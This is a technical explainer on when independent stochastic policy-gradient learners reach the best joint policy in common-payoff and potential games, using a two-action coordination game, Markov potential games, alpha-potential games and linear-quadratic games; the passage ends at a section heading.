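# When stochastic policy gradient reaches the best joint policy in a game

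## Background: joint policies, policy gradients and stationary points

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour actions that earn more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each agent's reward can depend on what all of them do. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities, and the policies of all agents together form a joint policy. Policy gradient methods describe a policy by adjustable numbers, called parameters, and change them in the direction estimated from sampled play to raise expected reward.

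Agents that all receive the same reward may not learn the joint policy that earns the most. Whether they do depends on how the reward varies with their parameters and on how noisy gradient ascent behaves on that function. A game with two agents and two actions is enough to show most of the difficulties.

### A game with two actions

Two agents simultaneously choose a or b. Each receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. This is a common-payoff game because the agents always receive the same reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* to show how agents that learn separately can get stuck.

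Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 plays a, and $q$ the probability that agent 2 does. The agents randomise independently, which makes their joint policy a product policy: the chance of any pair of actions is one agent's probability times the other's. Both play a with probability $pq$ and both play b with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, so the expected reward is

$$J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq,$$

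and its gradient is

$$\nabla J(p,q) = (3q-1,\; 3p-1).$$

The first entry is the rate at which reward changes when agent 1 alone raises $p$, and it does not depend on $p$. Action a gives an average reward of $2q$ and action b gives $1-q$, so agent 1 gains by playing a more often exactly when $q$ is above 1/3.

Three points of the square of possible policies matter. At $(1,1)$ both agents always play a and the reward is 2, the global optimum. At $(0,0)$ both always play b and the reward is 1. Near that corner the reward differs from 1 by $-p-q+3pq$, and for small $p$ and $q$ the product is tiny next to the sum, so every nearby joint policy is worse. The corner is a local optimum with half the value of the best one. At $(1/3,1/3)$ both entries of the gradient are zero and the reward is 2/3. Rewriting the reward as

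$$J(p,q) = \tfrac{2}{3} + 3\left(p-\tfrac13\right)\left(q-\tfrac13\right)$$

makes the shape around this point plain. If both agents raise their probabilities by $t$, or both lower them by $t$, the reward rises by $3t^2$. If one raises and the other lowers, it falls by $3t^2$. The point is therefore a saddle. It is also a strict saddle, meaning that at least one direction out of it has strictly positive curvature: the matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues $+3$ and $-3$, and the positive one belongs to the direction in which both agents move together.

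When $p$ and $q$ are both below 1/3, both slopes are negative, so gradient ascent moves the agents to $(0,0)$. If agents at $(0,0)$ switch to playing a with probability 0.1 each, the rewarding pair (a,a) occurs in 1% of rounds, a mismatch occurs in 18%, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.83. Along the diagonal $p=q$, the reward falls until both probabilities reach 1/3, then rises, returning to 1 when both reach 2/3.

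A central controller that picked the pair of actions itself could move from (b,b) to (a,a) without its expected reward falling along the way. If $x_{aa}$ and $x_{bb}$ are the probabilities of the two matching pairs, its expected reward is the linear function $2x_{aa} + x_{bb}$. Moving 0.1 of probability directly from (b,b) to (a,a) raises this reward from 1 to 1.1. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the trap at $(0,0)$ exists because the agents must randomise separately.

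### Markov games and values

Most problems of interest involve a sequence of decisions. The standard model is the Markov game, which many papers call a stochastic game. It has $n$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, a rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability of moving to state $s'$ after joint action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r_i(s,a)$ for each agent $i$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) defines the value of a state to agent $i$, and the agent's overall objective, as

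$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_i(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\, r_i(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 r_i(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]\ \text{ with } s_0=s, \qquad J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s}\rho(s)\,V_i^{\pi}(s).$$

In a common-payoff game, all the $J_i$ are the same function $J$. The two-action game is a Markov game with a single state. Playing it forever multiplies its reward function by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which changes the scale but doesn't move the three points.

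### Two ways to write a policy as numbers

In the direct parameterisation the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, $\theta_{s,a}=\pi(a\mid s)$. They have to stay non-negative and sum to one in each state, and a gradient step can break both rules, so the algorithm projects the result back to the nearest valid set of probabilities. In the softmax parameterisation the parameters are unrestricted scores, or logits, and

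$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(\theta_{s,a})}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta_{s,a'})}.$$

The softmax parameterization needs no projection. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, describe the direct and softmax parameterizations as complete because each can represent any stochastic policy, but a softmax policy becomes deterministic only in the limit, as scores go to infinity.

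This difference affects what a small gradient means. Write $u$ for the score of a minus the score of b for agent 1, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = p(1-p)(3q-1).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as agent 1 becomes nearly deterministic, whatever agent 2 does. At $p=0.99$, $q=0.01$, the agents almost always mismatch and earn about 0.03. The slope for agent 1 is about $-0.97$ in the direct parameterisation but about $-0.01$ in the softmax one. Agarwal and colleagues treat such vanishing gradients at poor, nearly deterministic policies as a practical problem even for a single agent. A proof that the softmax gradient tends to zero therefore does not show that the agents are near a good policy, or near a point that is stationary in the direct parameterisation.

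### Estimating the gradient from play

The agents do not know the function $J$. They can estimate its gradient because of the policy gradient theorem. Let $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted reward after joint action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the discounted share of time that play spends in state $s$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J_i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)\Big].$$

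The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the score function, the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a single-agent form of the theorem for any differentiable policy. They stressed that the formula contains no derivative of $d^{\pi}$, even though changing the policy changes which states come up. An agent can therefore sample states simply by playing.

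That leaves $Q$, which the agents do not know either. The REINFORCE estimator puts the return, the total reward that actually followed, in its place. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for networks of randomly firing units that all receive one broadcast reward, a common-payoff game in all but name. For a sampled run of play of length $T$, agent $i$'s estimate is

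$$\hat g_i = R_i\sum_{k=0}^{T}\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,k}\mid s_k),$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of agent $i$'s rewards over the run. Under a product policy the log-probability of a joint action is a sum with one term per agent, and only agent $i$'s own term depends on $\theta_i$. The agent needs its own actions and rewards and the states it passed through, and nothing about what the others did. Williams showed that the estimate is unbiased in the one-decision case: its average is the true gradient. It stays so after subtracting from the reward a baseline, any number that does not depend on the action just drawn, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the noise.

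Single-round gradient estimates are noisy. Take $p=q=1/2$ with softmax policies, where agent 1's score is $1-p$ after playing a and $-p$ after playing b. One round in four gives (a,a) and an estimate of $2\times\tfrac12=1$. One in four gives (b,b) and an estimate of $-\tfrac12$. The other half are mismatches, where the reward and the estimate are both 0. The mean is 1/8, which agrees with $p(1-p)(3q-1)$, but the standard deviation is about 0.54, more than four times the mean. Averaging over a hundred rounds reduces the standard deviation to about 0.05. At the saddle, the estimates average to zero, but each one is $+4/3$, $-1/3$ or 0, so learners that follow samples do not stay there as learners with exact gradients would.

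The randomness comes partly from the environment, through the starting state, the transitions and sometimes the reward, and partly from the agents sampling their actions. For agent 1, agent 2's sampling adds noise to the reward, and the distribution of that noise shifts as agent 2 learns. The value is an infinite sum, so cutting every run at the same fixed length biases the estimate. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) avoids this bias by treating $\gamma$ as the probability that play continues after each step. The run length $T$ is then random, and the undiscounted sum of rewards is an unbiased estimate of the value.

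Under direct parameterisation, the score of an action with probability $p$ is $1/p$, so the variance of the gradient estimate can grow without bound as $p$ approaches zero. Leonardos and colleagues address this by having each agent pick an action uniformly at random with a small probability $\alpha$. This also lowers the best reachable reward. With $\alpha=0.1$ in the two-action game, neither agent can play action $a$ more than 95 per cent of the time, and the best reachable reward falls from 2 to about 1.81.

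### A ladder of targets

Papers on policy gradient prove convergence to different kinds of endpoint, and sometimes use the same word for several of them. The table lists these kinds and shows which of the three points in the two-action game belong to each under the direct parameterisation.

| Target | Condition | Points that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary point | No small allowed change improves the objective to first order | (1/3,1/3), (0,0), (1,1) |
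| Point with no escape direction | Stationary, and no allowed direction of zero slope has strictly positive curvature | (0,0), (1,1) |
| Local optimum | No small change, by any group of agents, is an improvement | (0,0), (1,1) |
| Nash equilibrium | No single agent can gain by any change of its own, small or large | (1/3,1/3), (0,0), (1,1) |
| Best product policy | Highest common payoff when agents randomise independently | (1,1) |
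| Best centrally coordinated policy | Highest common payoff when one controller picks the joint action | (1,1) |

The definition of a stationary point considers only allowed moves, so the gradient there need not be zero. Formally, $\theta$ is stationary if $(\theta_i'-\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i(\theta)\le 0$ for every agent $i$ and every valid alternative $\theta_i'$. At $(0,0)$ the gradient is $(-1,-1)$, but the point is stationary because probabilities cannot go below zero and every allowed move reduces reward. The corner $(1,0)$ is not stationary because its gradient is $(-1,2)$, so either agent can increase its reward by switching actions.

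A point with no escape direction, which the optimisation literature calls a second-order stationary point, need not be a local optimum. For example, the function $x^3$ has zero slope and zero curvature at 0 but rises to the right of it. Second-order stationary points and local optima coincide when every stationary point that is not a local optimum is a strict saddle, and convergence proofs often assume this. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, complain that earlier papers claimed convergence to local optima from every starting point but proved only convergence to stationary points.

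Nash equilibrium stands a little to one side of this sequence, because it tests a different set of changes. A joint policy $\theta^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$J_i(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta_i}\, J_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every agent } i,$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else. The definition allows one agent to change as much as it likes while the others stay put. A local optimum has to withstand changes by many agents at once, but only small ones. At $(1/3,1/3)$ agent 1 earns 2/3 whatever it does, and so does agent 2, so neither has a reason to move and the point is a Nash equilibrium. Its Nash gap, the most that any agent could gain alone, is exactly zero, at a third of the best reward. Two agents moving together would gain at once.

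With general parameters, being a strict Nash equilibrium and being a local optimum do not imply each other. Suppose two agents choose real numbers $x$ and $y$ and both receive $3xy-x^2-y^2$. The point $(0,0)$ is a strict Nash equilibrium because either agent loses by moving alone, but it is not a local optimum because moving together along $x=y=t$ earns $t^2$. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues state in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient learners, but they check only moves by one agent at a time. They correctly argue that a local optimum need not be a Nash equilibrium. If one agent's reward has a low peak and a high peak when the other agent is held fixed, the pair can be at a local optimum on the low peak even though that agent would gain by jumping to the high one.

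For finite games with direct parameterisation, *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that stationary points and Nash equilibria are the same, provided that every policy visits every state with positive probability. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) contains the same equivalence for games that stop at random. The two-action game shows why this is plausible. The reward is linear in $p$ when $q$ is fixed, so if any large change in $p$ helps agent 1, a small one in the same direction helps too. *Gradient play in stochastic games* also proves, for common-payoff games among others, that strict Nash equilibria are exactly the strict local optima, and that an equilibrium in which every agent gives every action positive probability is a saddle, unless the objective is constant. The two corners and the saddle of the two-action game are examples.

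The equivalence holds only if the agents observe the state. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one agent steers a process between positions L, M and R without seeing where it is, and the team earns reward for time spent at L or R. If the agent pushes left half the time, the average reward is 2/3 and its slope is zero by symmetry. Pushing left a quarter of the time would earn 10/13. The stationary point at one half is the worst policy the agent could pick, so it is not a Nash equilibrium.

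Whether the last two rows of the table differ also depends on what the agents observe. When all agents see the state, some deterministic joint policy is optimal even for a central controller, and each agent can play its part of that policy, so independent agents can do as well as the controller. They do worse when the best plan needs coordinated randomness. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a diet that calls for vodka with pickles 10 per cent of the time and milk with cereal the other 90. If separate agents choose the drink and the food at those frequencies, 18 per cent of meals are mismatched. A central controller can also do better when agents have private observations, because it can pool them. "Best joint policy" therefore means the best policy that the agents can represent. For independent agents, this is the best product policy, which may fall short of what a central controller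 could achieve.

### What a full argument has to establish

A proof that the agents reach the best joint policy has to start with a single function whose gradient in each agent's parameters equals the gradient that agent follows. Without such a function, the agents have no common objective to increase, and their policies may cycle indefinitely. In a common-payoff game, the shared reward is this function. Other games need a potential function, whose change equals an agent's own gain whenever that agent alone changes policy. The proof must then show that the noisy updates converge to a stationary point. It must also rule out saddles, including some that are Nash equilibria. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that stochastic gradient learners almost never converge to strict saddles, even when these are equilibria of a potential game. Finally, the proof must show that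 the local optimum the agents reach is the global one.

This final step fails in the two-action game because the corner $(0,0)$ meets every condition on slope and curvature. How often the agents finish there depends on where they start and on the noise. This problem does not arise for a single agent with a finite table of states and actions. For the direct parameterisation, Agarwal and colleagues prove a property called gradient domination, which means that the distance from the optimal value is at most the gradient's size times a factor that depends on how well play covers the states. Any stationary point is therefore optimal. With several agents, the same bound holds for each agent only while the others' policies stay fixed. This guarantees that a stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, but it does not rule out $(0,0)$.

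## Checking that every agent's gradient comes from one function

In a common-payoff game, each agent follows its own part of the gradient of the shared reward $J$. With exact gradients and very small steps, the joint policy moves as $\dot\theta=\nabla J(\theta)$, and the reward changes at the rate $\nabla J\cdot\dot\theta=\|\nabla J\|^2$. This rate is positive except at a stationary point, so the agents never return to a joint policy they have left.

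When agents have different objectives, there may be no quantity that rises at every step. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* points out that gradient play between two agents can reproduce the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a repeating loop, and that three agents can reproduce the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

Agents that do come to rest may rest in a bad place. Take two agents who choose real numbers $x$ and $y$ and receive

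$$J_1=-x^2-3xy,\qquad J_2=\tfrac12y^2+3xy,$$

a case of a family that the same paper constructs. Gradient play converges to $(0,0)$ from every start. But with $x$ held at 0, agent 2 receives $\tfrac12y^2$, which is lowest at $y=0$, so agent 2 has settled on its own worst choice. It stays there because whenever $y$ drifts away, agent 1 responds in a way that pushes $y$ back. The paper proves that this cannot happen when all the gradients come from one function: every point that attracts the agents exponentially fast is then a local Nash equilibrium.

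### The symmetry test

To find out whether such a function exists, stack the agents' gradients into one vector field,

$$v(\theta)=\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}J_1(\theta),\,\dots,\,\nabla_{\theta_n}J_n(\theta)\big),$$

and differentiate it. The result is a square matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries give the rate at which each agent's gradient changes as each parameter changes. If $v$ is the gradient of some function $\Phi$, the Jacobian is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Phi$, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. The converse also holds when the set of parameters is convex, as sets of policies are. A smooth game therefore has a potential function exactly when

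$$\frac{\partial^2 J_i}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial^2 J_j}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

for every parameter $\theta_i$ of one agent and $\theta_j$ of another, at every joint policy. One asymmetric point is enough to rule a potential out, while symmetry at a single point proves nothing.

If the game passes, adding up the gradients along a straight line from any reference policy $z$ recovers the potential:

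$$\Phi(\theta)=\int_0^1 v\big(z+r(\theta-z)\big)\cdot(\theta-z)\,dr.$$

*An α-Potential Game Framework for N-Player Dynamic Games* (Guo, Li and Zhang, 2024) extends this formula to continuous-time games, where a strategy is a whole path of decisions.

In the two-action game, $v=(3q-1,\,3p-1)$, so the Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and 3s off it. It is symmetric, and integrating $v$ from $z=(0,0)$ gives $\Phi=3pq-p-q$, which is the shared reward minus 1.

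The test can succeed even when the agents earn different amounts. Suppose agent 1 also receives a bonus of 5 whenever agent 2 plays b. The bonus adds $5(1-q)$ to $J_1$, but agent 1 cannot influence $q$, so its gradient stays the same. The agents learn exactly as before and $\Phi$ still peaks at $(1,1)$, although the total payoff is now highest at $(0,0)$.

The test should use independent coordinates such as $p$ and $q$, because action probabilities have to sum to one. Treating the probabilities of a and b as separate variables creates a false asymmetry in the game with the bonus. Switching to softmax scores does not affect whether a potential exists, provided each agent has its own parameters, because the same $\Phi$ can be written as a function of the scores.

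A difference in scale between the agents' rewards also breaks the symmetry, but harmlessly. If agent 2 receives ten times the shared reward, the off-diagonal entries become 3 and 30, and dividing agent 2's gradient by ten restores the symmetry. In general, a game has a weighted potential $\Phi$ if there are positive constants $w_i$ with $w_i\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i=\nabla_{\theta_i}\Phi$. Agents who follow their own gradients then climb $\Phi$ with unequal step sizes, and $\Phi$ rises at the rate $\sum_i\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\Phi\|^2/w_i$.

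Matching pennies fails the test under any rescaling. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if their actions match and loses 1 if they differ, so $J_1=(2p-1)(2q-1)$ and $J_2=-J_1$. The gradients and their Jacobian are

$$v=(4q-2,\;2-4p),\qquad Dv=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\-4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries have opposite signs, and no positive weights can make them equal. The eigenvalues are $\pm4i$, so with very small steps the joint policy circles the Nash equilibrium $(1/2,1/2)$ at a constant distance. With a finite step size $\eta$, each update multiplies the squared distance by $1+16\eta^2$, and the joint policy spirals outwards. At $\eta=0.01$, agents that start at $(0.75,0.5)$ reach the edge of the square after roughly 870 updates. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't bring the agents closer to the equilibrium.

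The eigenvalues can also quickly rule out a game. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, and they stay real when its rows are multiplied by positive weights. So if there is a complex pair of eigenvalues at any joint policy, the game has neither an ordinary nor a weighted potential.

### Markov potential games

In a game with many states, the test applies to long-run values rather than immediate rewards. Leonardos and colleagues call a game a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi_s$ of the joint policy, one for each starting state $s$, such that

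$$\Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})=V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)-V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

for every agent, every state and every pair of policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_i'$. Moving terms across the equation shows that $V_i-\Phi_s$ does not change when agent $i$ alone changes policy, so the difference can depend only on the other agents:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi_s(\pi)+U_{i,s}(\pi_{-i}).$$

Differentiating with respect to agent $i$'s own policy removes $U_{i,s}$, which leaves $\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i=\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi$. If all agents update at once with the same step size, their steps together make one gradient step on $\Phi$. Under the direct parameterisation, each agent must then project its policy back onto valid probabilities. The combined update is still a projected gradient step on $\Phi$, because the squared distance between joint policies is a sum with one term per agent, so projecting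 each agent's policy separately gives the same result as projecting the joint policy. If each agent's gradient estimate is unbiased, the estimates together form an unbiased estimate of $\nabla\Phi$. The agents do not need to know $\Phi$ or that it exists. Leonardos and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that independent learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

A game can have a potential for the immediate rewards in every state and still have no potential overall. In their simplest example, agent A receives 2 in state 0 and agent B receives 2 in state 1, regardless of the actions. Because the rewards don't depend on the actions, they trivially have a potential in each state. But the actions determine the next state: play stays in the same state if the two actions match and moves to the other if they differ. A wants to be in state 0 and B in state 1, so they are playing matching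 pennies over the transitions. If A commits to one action in state 0, B can always choose the action that leads to state 1, and A would then want to switch. The game thus has no Nash equilibrium in deterministic policies, which means it has no potential. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, because from a joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ the agents can switch one by one to deterministic best responses without lowering $\Phi$.

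A game can also fail when the agents broadly want the same thing. Return to the two-action game in which agent 1 earns a bonus of 5 when agent 2 plays b, and suppose that play continues with probability $\gamma$ after a match but ends after a mismatch. The chance of a match is $m=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, so the bonuses are worth $B=5(1-q)/(1-\gamma m)$ over the whole run, and

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial p}=\frac{5\gamma(1-q)(2q-1)}{(1-\gamma m)^2}.$$

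Agent 1 still cannot affect whether it gets the bonus in a given round, but it now affects how many rounds are played. The derivative varies with $q$, and agent 2's gradient contains no matching term, so the symmetry no longer holds. Leonardos and colleagues find the same effect in a coordination game where play continues after one joint action and ends after any other.

A Markov potential game can contain a state whose rewards have no potential. In one example, two agents play a constant-sum game, and in the next step each receives what the other earned, scaled up by $1/\gamma$ to cancel the discounting. Both collect the same discounted total over the two steps, so neither gains at the other's expense. Play then moves to a state whose rewards do have a potential, and returns to the start with a probability that the agents cannot affect.

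In games with a potential in every state, either of two conditions has been proved sufficient for every agent's gradient to come from one function. The first is that the agents' actions do not affect the transitions. The second allows any transitions but restricts the part of each agent's reward that depends only on the other agents. In any given state, the discounted sum of that part must have the same derivative with respect to each of the agent's action probabilities, so that shifting probability between actions does not change the sum. Common-payoff games have no such part, so they satisfy the second condition whatever their transitions.

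### Games that are almost potential games

Private rewards can easily prevent a game from having an exact potential. For example, a team of robots might share a reward for deliveries while each robot also loses a little reward for its own battery use. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows the change in an agent's value when it alone changes policy to differ from the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$.

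If a joint policy maximises such a $\Phi$, no agent can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating, because deviating cannot increase $\Phi$ and the agent's gain exceeds the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$. Every game with finitely many states and actions satisfies the definition for some $\alpha$, because $\Phi=0$ works if $\alpha$ is large enough. The definition is useful only when $\alpha$ is small compared with the rewards at stake, which it cannot be in matching pennies. The four pairs of actions in that game form a cycle in which one agent switches action at each step and gains 2, for a total of 8. The changes in $\Phi$ around the cycle sum to zero, so for at least one switch the agent's gain and the change in $\Phi$ differ by 2 or more. Since no agent can ever gain more than 2 by deviating in this game, the guarantee holds for every joint policy and doesn't help to identify a good one.

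The symmetry test has a quantitative version. Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework bounds $\alpha$ by four times the largest total asymmetry between one agent's second derivatives and those of the others. The bound can be loose, as in matching pennies, where it gives 32 but the true value is 2. If each agent is affected by the others only through averages over the whole population, the bound shows that $\alpha$ falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ agents, even if the agents differ from one another. The 2023 paper has a similar result for congestion games, where agents share resources such as roads and each adds only $1/N$ of the load.

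For a team with private rewards of size at most $\kappa$, Guo and colleagues prove $\alpha\le2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.01$, this bound is 200, twice the highest value that a team reward between 0 and 1 can reach. Using the team's value as $\Phi$ gives a much smaller bound. An agent's private rewards add up to at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ in either direction, so changing policy can shift them by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 in this example. Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates of $\alpha$, obtained by solving a linear programme with infinitely many constraints, also grow much more slowly with $\gamma$ than their formula.

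This error also affects learning. Guo and colleagues measure the most any single agent could gain by changing its own policy, averaged over all updates. For projected gradient ascent with exact action values, their bound on this average falls with more training to a floor of order $N^{3/2}\sqrt{\alpha}$, times factors for the discount, the number of actions and the coverage of states. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) extends the guarantees to agents that see only their own realised costs, including agents that learn from one continuous run of play. If $\Phi$ is the discounted value of some one-step function, $\alpha$ appears in Etesami's bounds only as a single added term.

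All these results concern approximate Nash equilibria and do not restore the argument that the agents cannot cycle. Multiplying the payoffs of matching pennies by 0.001 reduces $\alpha$ to 0.002, but exact gradient play still cycles, only more slowly.

### What gradient play does without a potential

For finite one-state games, a graph can partly predict where learning will end. It has a node for each combination of actions, and an arrow wherever a single agent gains by switching. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow leaving the set. The two-action game has two, (a,a) and (b,b), while in matching pennies all four nodes form one. In *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) study the replicator dynamic, a learning rule in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its advantage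 over the agent's average payoff. Earlier work had shown that each of this rule's attractors, the sets that draw in all nearby play, contains at least one sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou disprove the conjecture that attractors and sink equilibria correspond one to one, using a two-agent game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor. The correspondence holds for potential games and zero-sum games, but nobody yet knows how to compute where learning will end in general.

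Linear-quadratic games show how little can remain even when the equilibria themselves are easy to describe. Several agents steer one system whose state $z$ is a list of numbers:

$$z(t+1)=Az(t)+\sum_iB_iu_i(t),\qquad u_i(t)=-K_iz(t).$$

Agent $i$ adjusts the matrix $K_i$ to reduce its own cost, the sum over time of $z^{\top}Q_iz+u_i^{\top}R_iu_i$. With one agent, policy gradient finds the optimum. In reviewing the literature, Etesami notes that requiring an exact potential is restrictive in these games when every agent observes the full state.

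*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) proves that the stationary points of gradient play are exactly the Nash equilibria if the starting states vary in every direction. As in finite games, this follows from applying the single-agent result to each agent with the others' policies fixed. The paper also proves that if the Jacobian at an equilibrium has eigenvalues with both positive and negative real parts, and none with real part zero, agents that start at random near that equilibrium converge to it with probability zero. If it is the only equilibrium, there is no other point for them to converge to.

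To see how common this is, they sampled games with two agents, a two-dimensional state and two parameters per agent, drawing 1,000 matrices $A$ for each setting of the costs. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 per cent of the games had an equilibrium of this kind. In two of them they ran gradient play with a step size of 0.05 from starts within 0.25 of the equilibrium. The agents moved away and settled into a loop, and their average policy over time did not match the equilibrium either. In one of these games the Jacobian at the equilibrium has eigenvalues 9.76, 0.54 and $-0.01\pm0.08i$. Because the agents are descending their costs, they move toward the equilibrium in the directions with positive eigenvalues and spiral away from it in the plane of the complex pair, whose real part is negative. Because the Jacobian has complex eigenvalues, this game also has no potential, weighted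 or not. The percentages show that the failures are not rare accidents, but they are weak evidence about other applications because the games are small and the researchers chose the costs.

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, reply that convergence returns if the system is noisy enough. They add a random disturbance to the state at every step, stop play after $T$ steps, let each agent use a different $K_i$ at each step, and assume that the equilibrium is unique. Their main theorem concerns natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the state's covariance matrix. It states that the agents approach the equilibrium at an exponential rate if

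$$\frac{\sigma_X^5}{\|\Sigma_{K^*}\|}>20(N-1)^2T^2d\;\frac{\gamma_B^4\,(C_{\max}+\psi)^4}{\sigma_Q^2\,\sigma_R^2}\left(\frac{\bar\rho^{\,2T}-1}{\bar\rho^{\,2}-1}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_X$ measures the randomness of the starting state and the disturbances in the direction where that randomness is weakest, and $\Sigma_{K^*}$ is the total state covariance at equilibrium. The state has $d$ dimensions, $\gamma_B$ measures the strongest influence any agent has on the state, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_R$ are the smallest cost weights. The highest equilibrium cost of any agent is $C_{\max}$, $\psi$ measures how far the initial policies are from equilibrium, and $\bar\rho$ bounds how fast the state can grow. They prove a similar theorem for ordinary policy gradient under stricter conditions.

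The noise seems to matter less than the paper suggests. Doubling all the covariances also doubles all the costs, which multiplies both sides of the condition by 16 and leaves it just as hard to satisfy. More noise helps only if it is added in directions that had little. When the agents know the system, the natural gradient update depends only on $A$, the $B_i$, the cost matrices and the current policies, so the agents pass through the same sequence of policies at any noise level. The condition mostly restricts how strongly the agents affect one another. It holds trivially for one agent, and it becomes easy to meet in large populations where each agent's influence shrinks as $1/N$. The paper's examples of games that satisfy it last one or two steps and have control entries of at most 0.05.

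Hambly and colleagues found convergence, with suitable starting points and step sizes, in a finite-horizon version of the games that Mazumdar and colleagues had used. They also found it in a game that violates the theorem's condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The counterexamples from Mazumdar and colleagues have an infinite horizon, no disturbances and policies that stay the same over time, so the two papers do not contradict each other. The disturbances in the theorem act on the state, so they are part of the game. Sampling noise in the gradient estimates leaves the game and its saddle equilibria unchanged, and stochastic gradient learners avoid those equilibria too, so the theorem does not show that noisy gradient estimates restore convergence.

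A weaker guarantee survives in general games, for agents that already start close to a suitable equilibrium. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* considers a Nash policy $\pi^*$ for which some $\mu>0$ satisfies

$$v(\pi)\cdot(\pi-\pi^*)\le-\mu\,\|\pi-\pi^*\|^2$$

at all joint policies $\pi$ near $\pi^*$. The combined gradient then always has a component pointing back towards $\pi^*$, so the distance to $\pi^*$ shrinks and takes over the role of the missing potential within that neighbourhood. The paper calls such policies second-order stationary, a stronger requirement than the absence of an escape direction. It defines them through the Jacobian, by $(\pi-\pi^*)^{\top}Dv(\pi^*)(\pi-\pi^*)<0$ for every other policy $\pi$. No policy in a one-state game meets that definition as written, because the expression is zero whenever one agent moves alone. The convergence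 proof uses the inequality above, which does hold at strict equilibria.

The theorem covers step sizes that shrink as the number of episodes $n$ grows. For any chosen probability below 1, agents that start close enough to $\pi^*$ converge to it with at least that probability if the steps are small enough. With unbiased gradient estimates of bounded variance, the expected squared distance to $\pi^*$ falls as $1/n$, given that the agents stay near $\pi^*$. With REINFORCE and a gradually shrinking amount of random exploration, it falls as $1/\sqrt n$. If $\pi^*$ is deterministic and strict, a small change to the algorithm makes the agents reach it exactly after finitely many episodes. In the changed algorithm, each agent keeps a running total of its gradient steps and projects this total only to obtain the policy it plays. The total moves far beyond the corner of the policy set, so one bad estimate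 no longer moves the policy away from $\pi^*$.

The guarantee is local because the game may have other equilibria or loops that attract play, and because a run of unlucky samples can always move the agents out of the neighbourhood. It also applies regardless of how good the equilibrium is. In the two-action game, the left-hand side of the inequality at $(0,0)$ is $6pq-p-q$, which is negative for all small $p$ and $q$ that are not both zero. Agents that start near this inferior corner therefore have the same guarantee of converging to it as agents that start near $(1,1)$ have of converging to that corner.

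## Showing that noisy updates reach a Nash equilibrium

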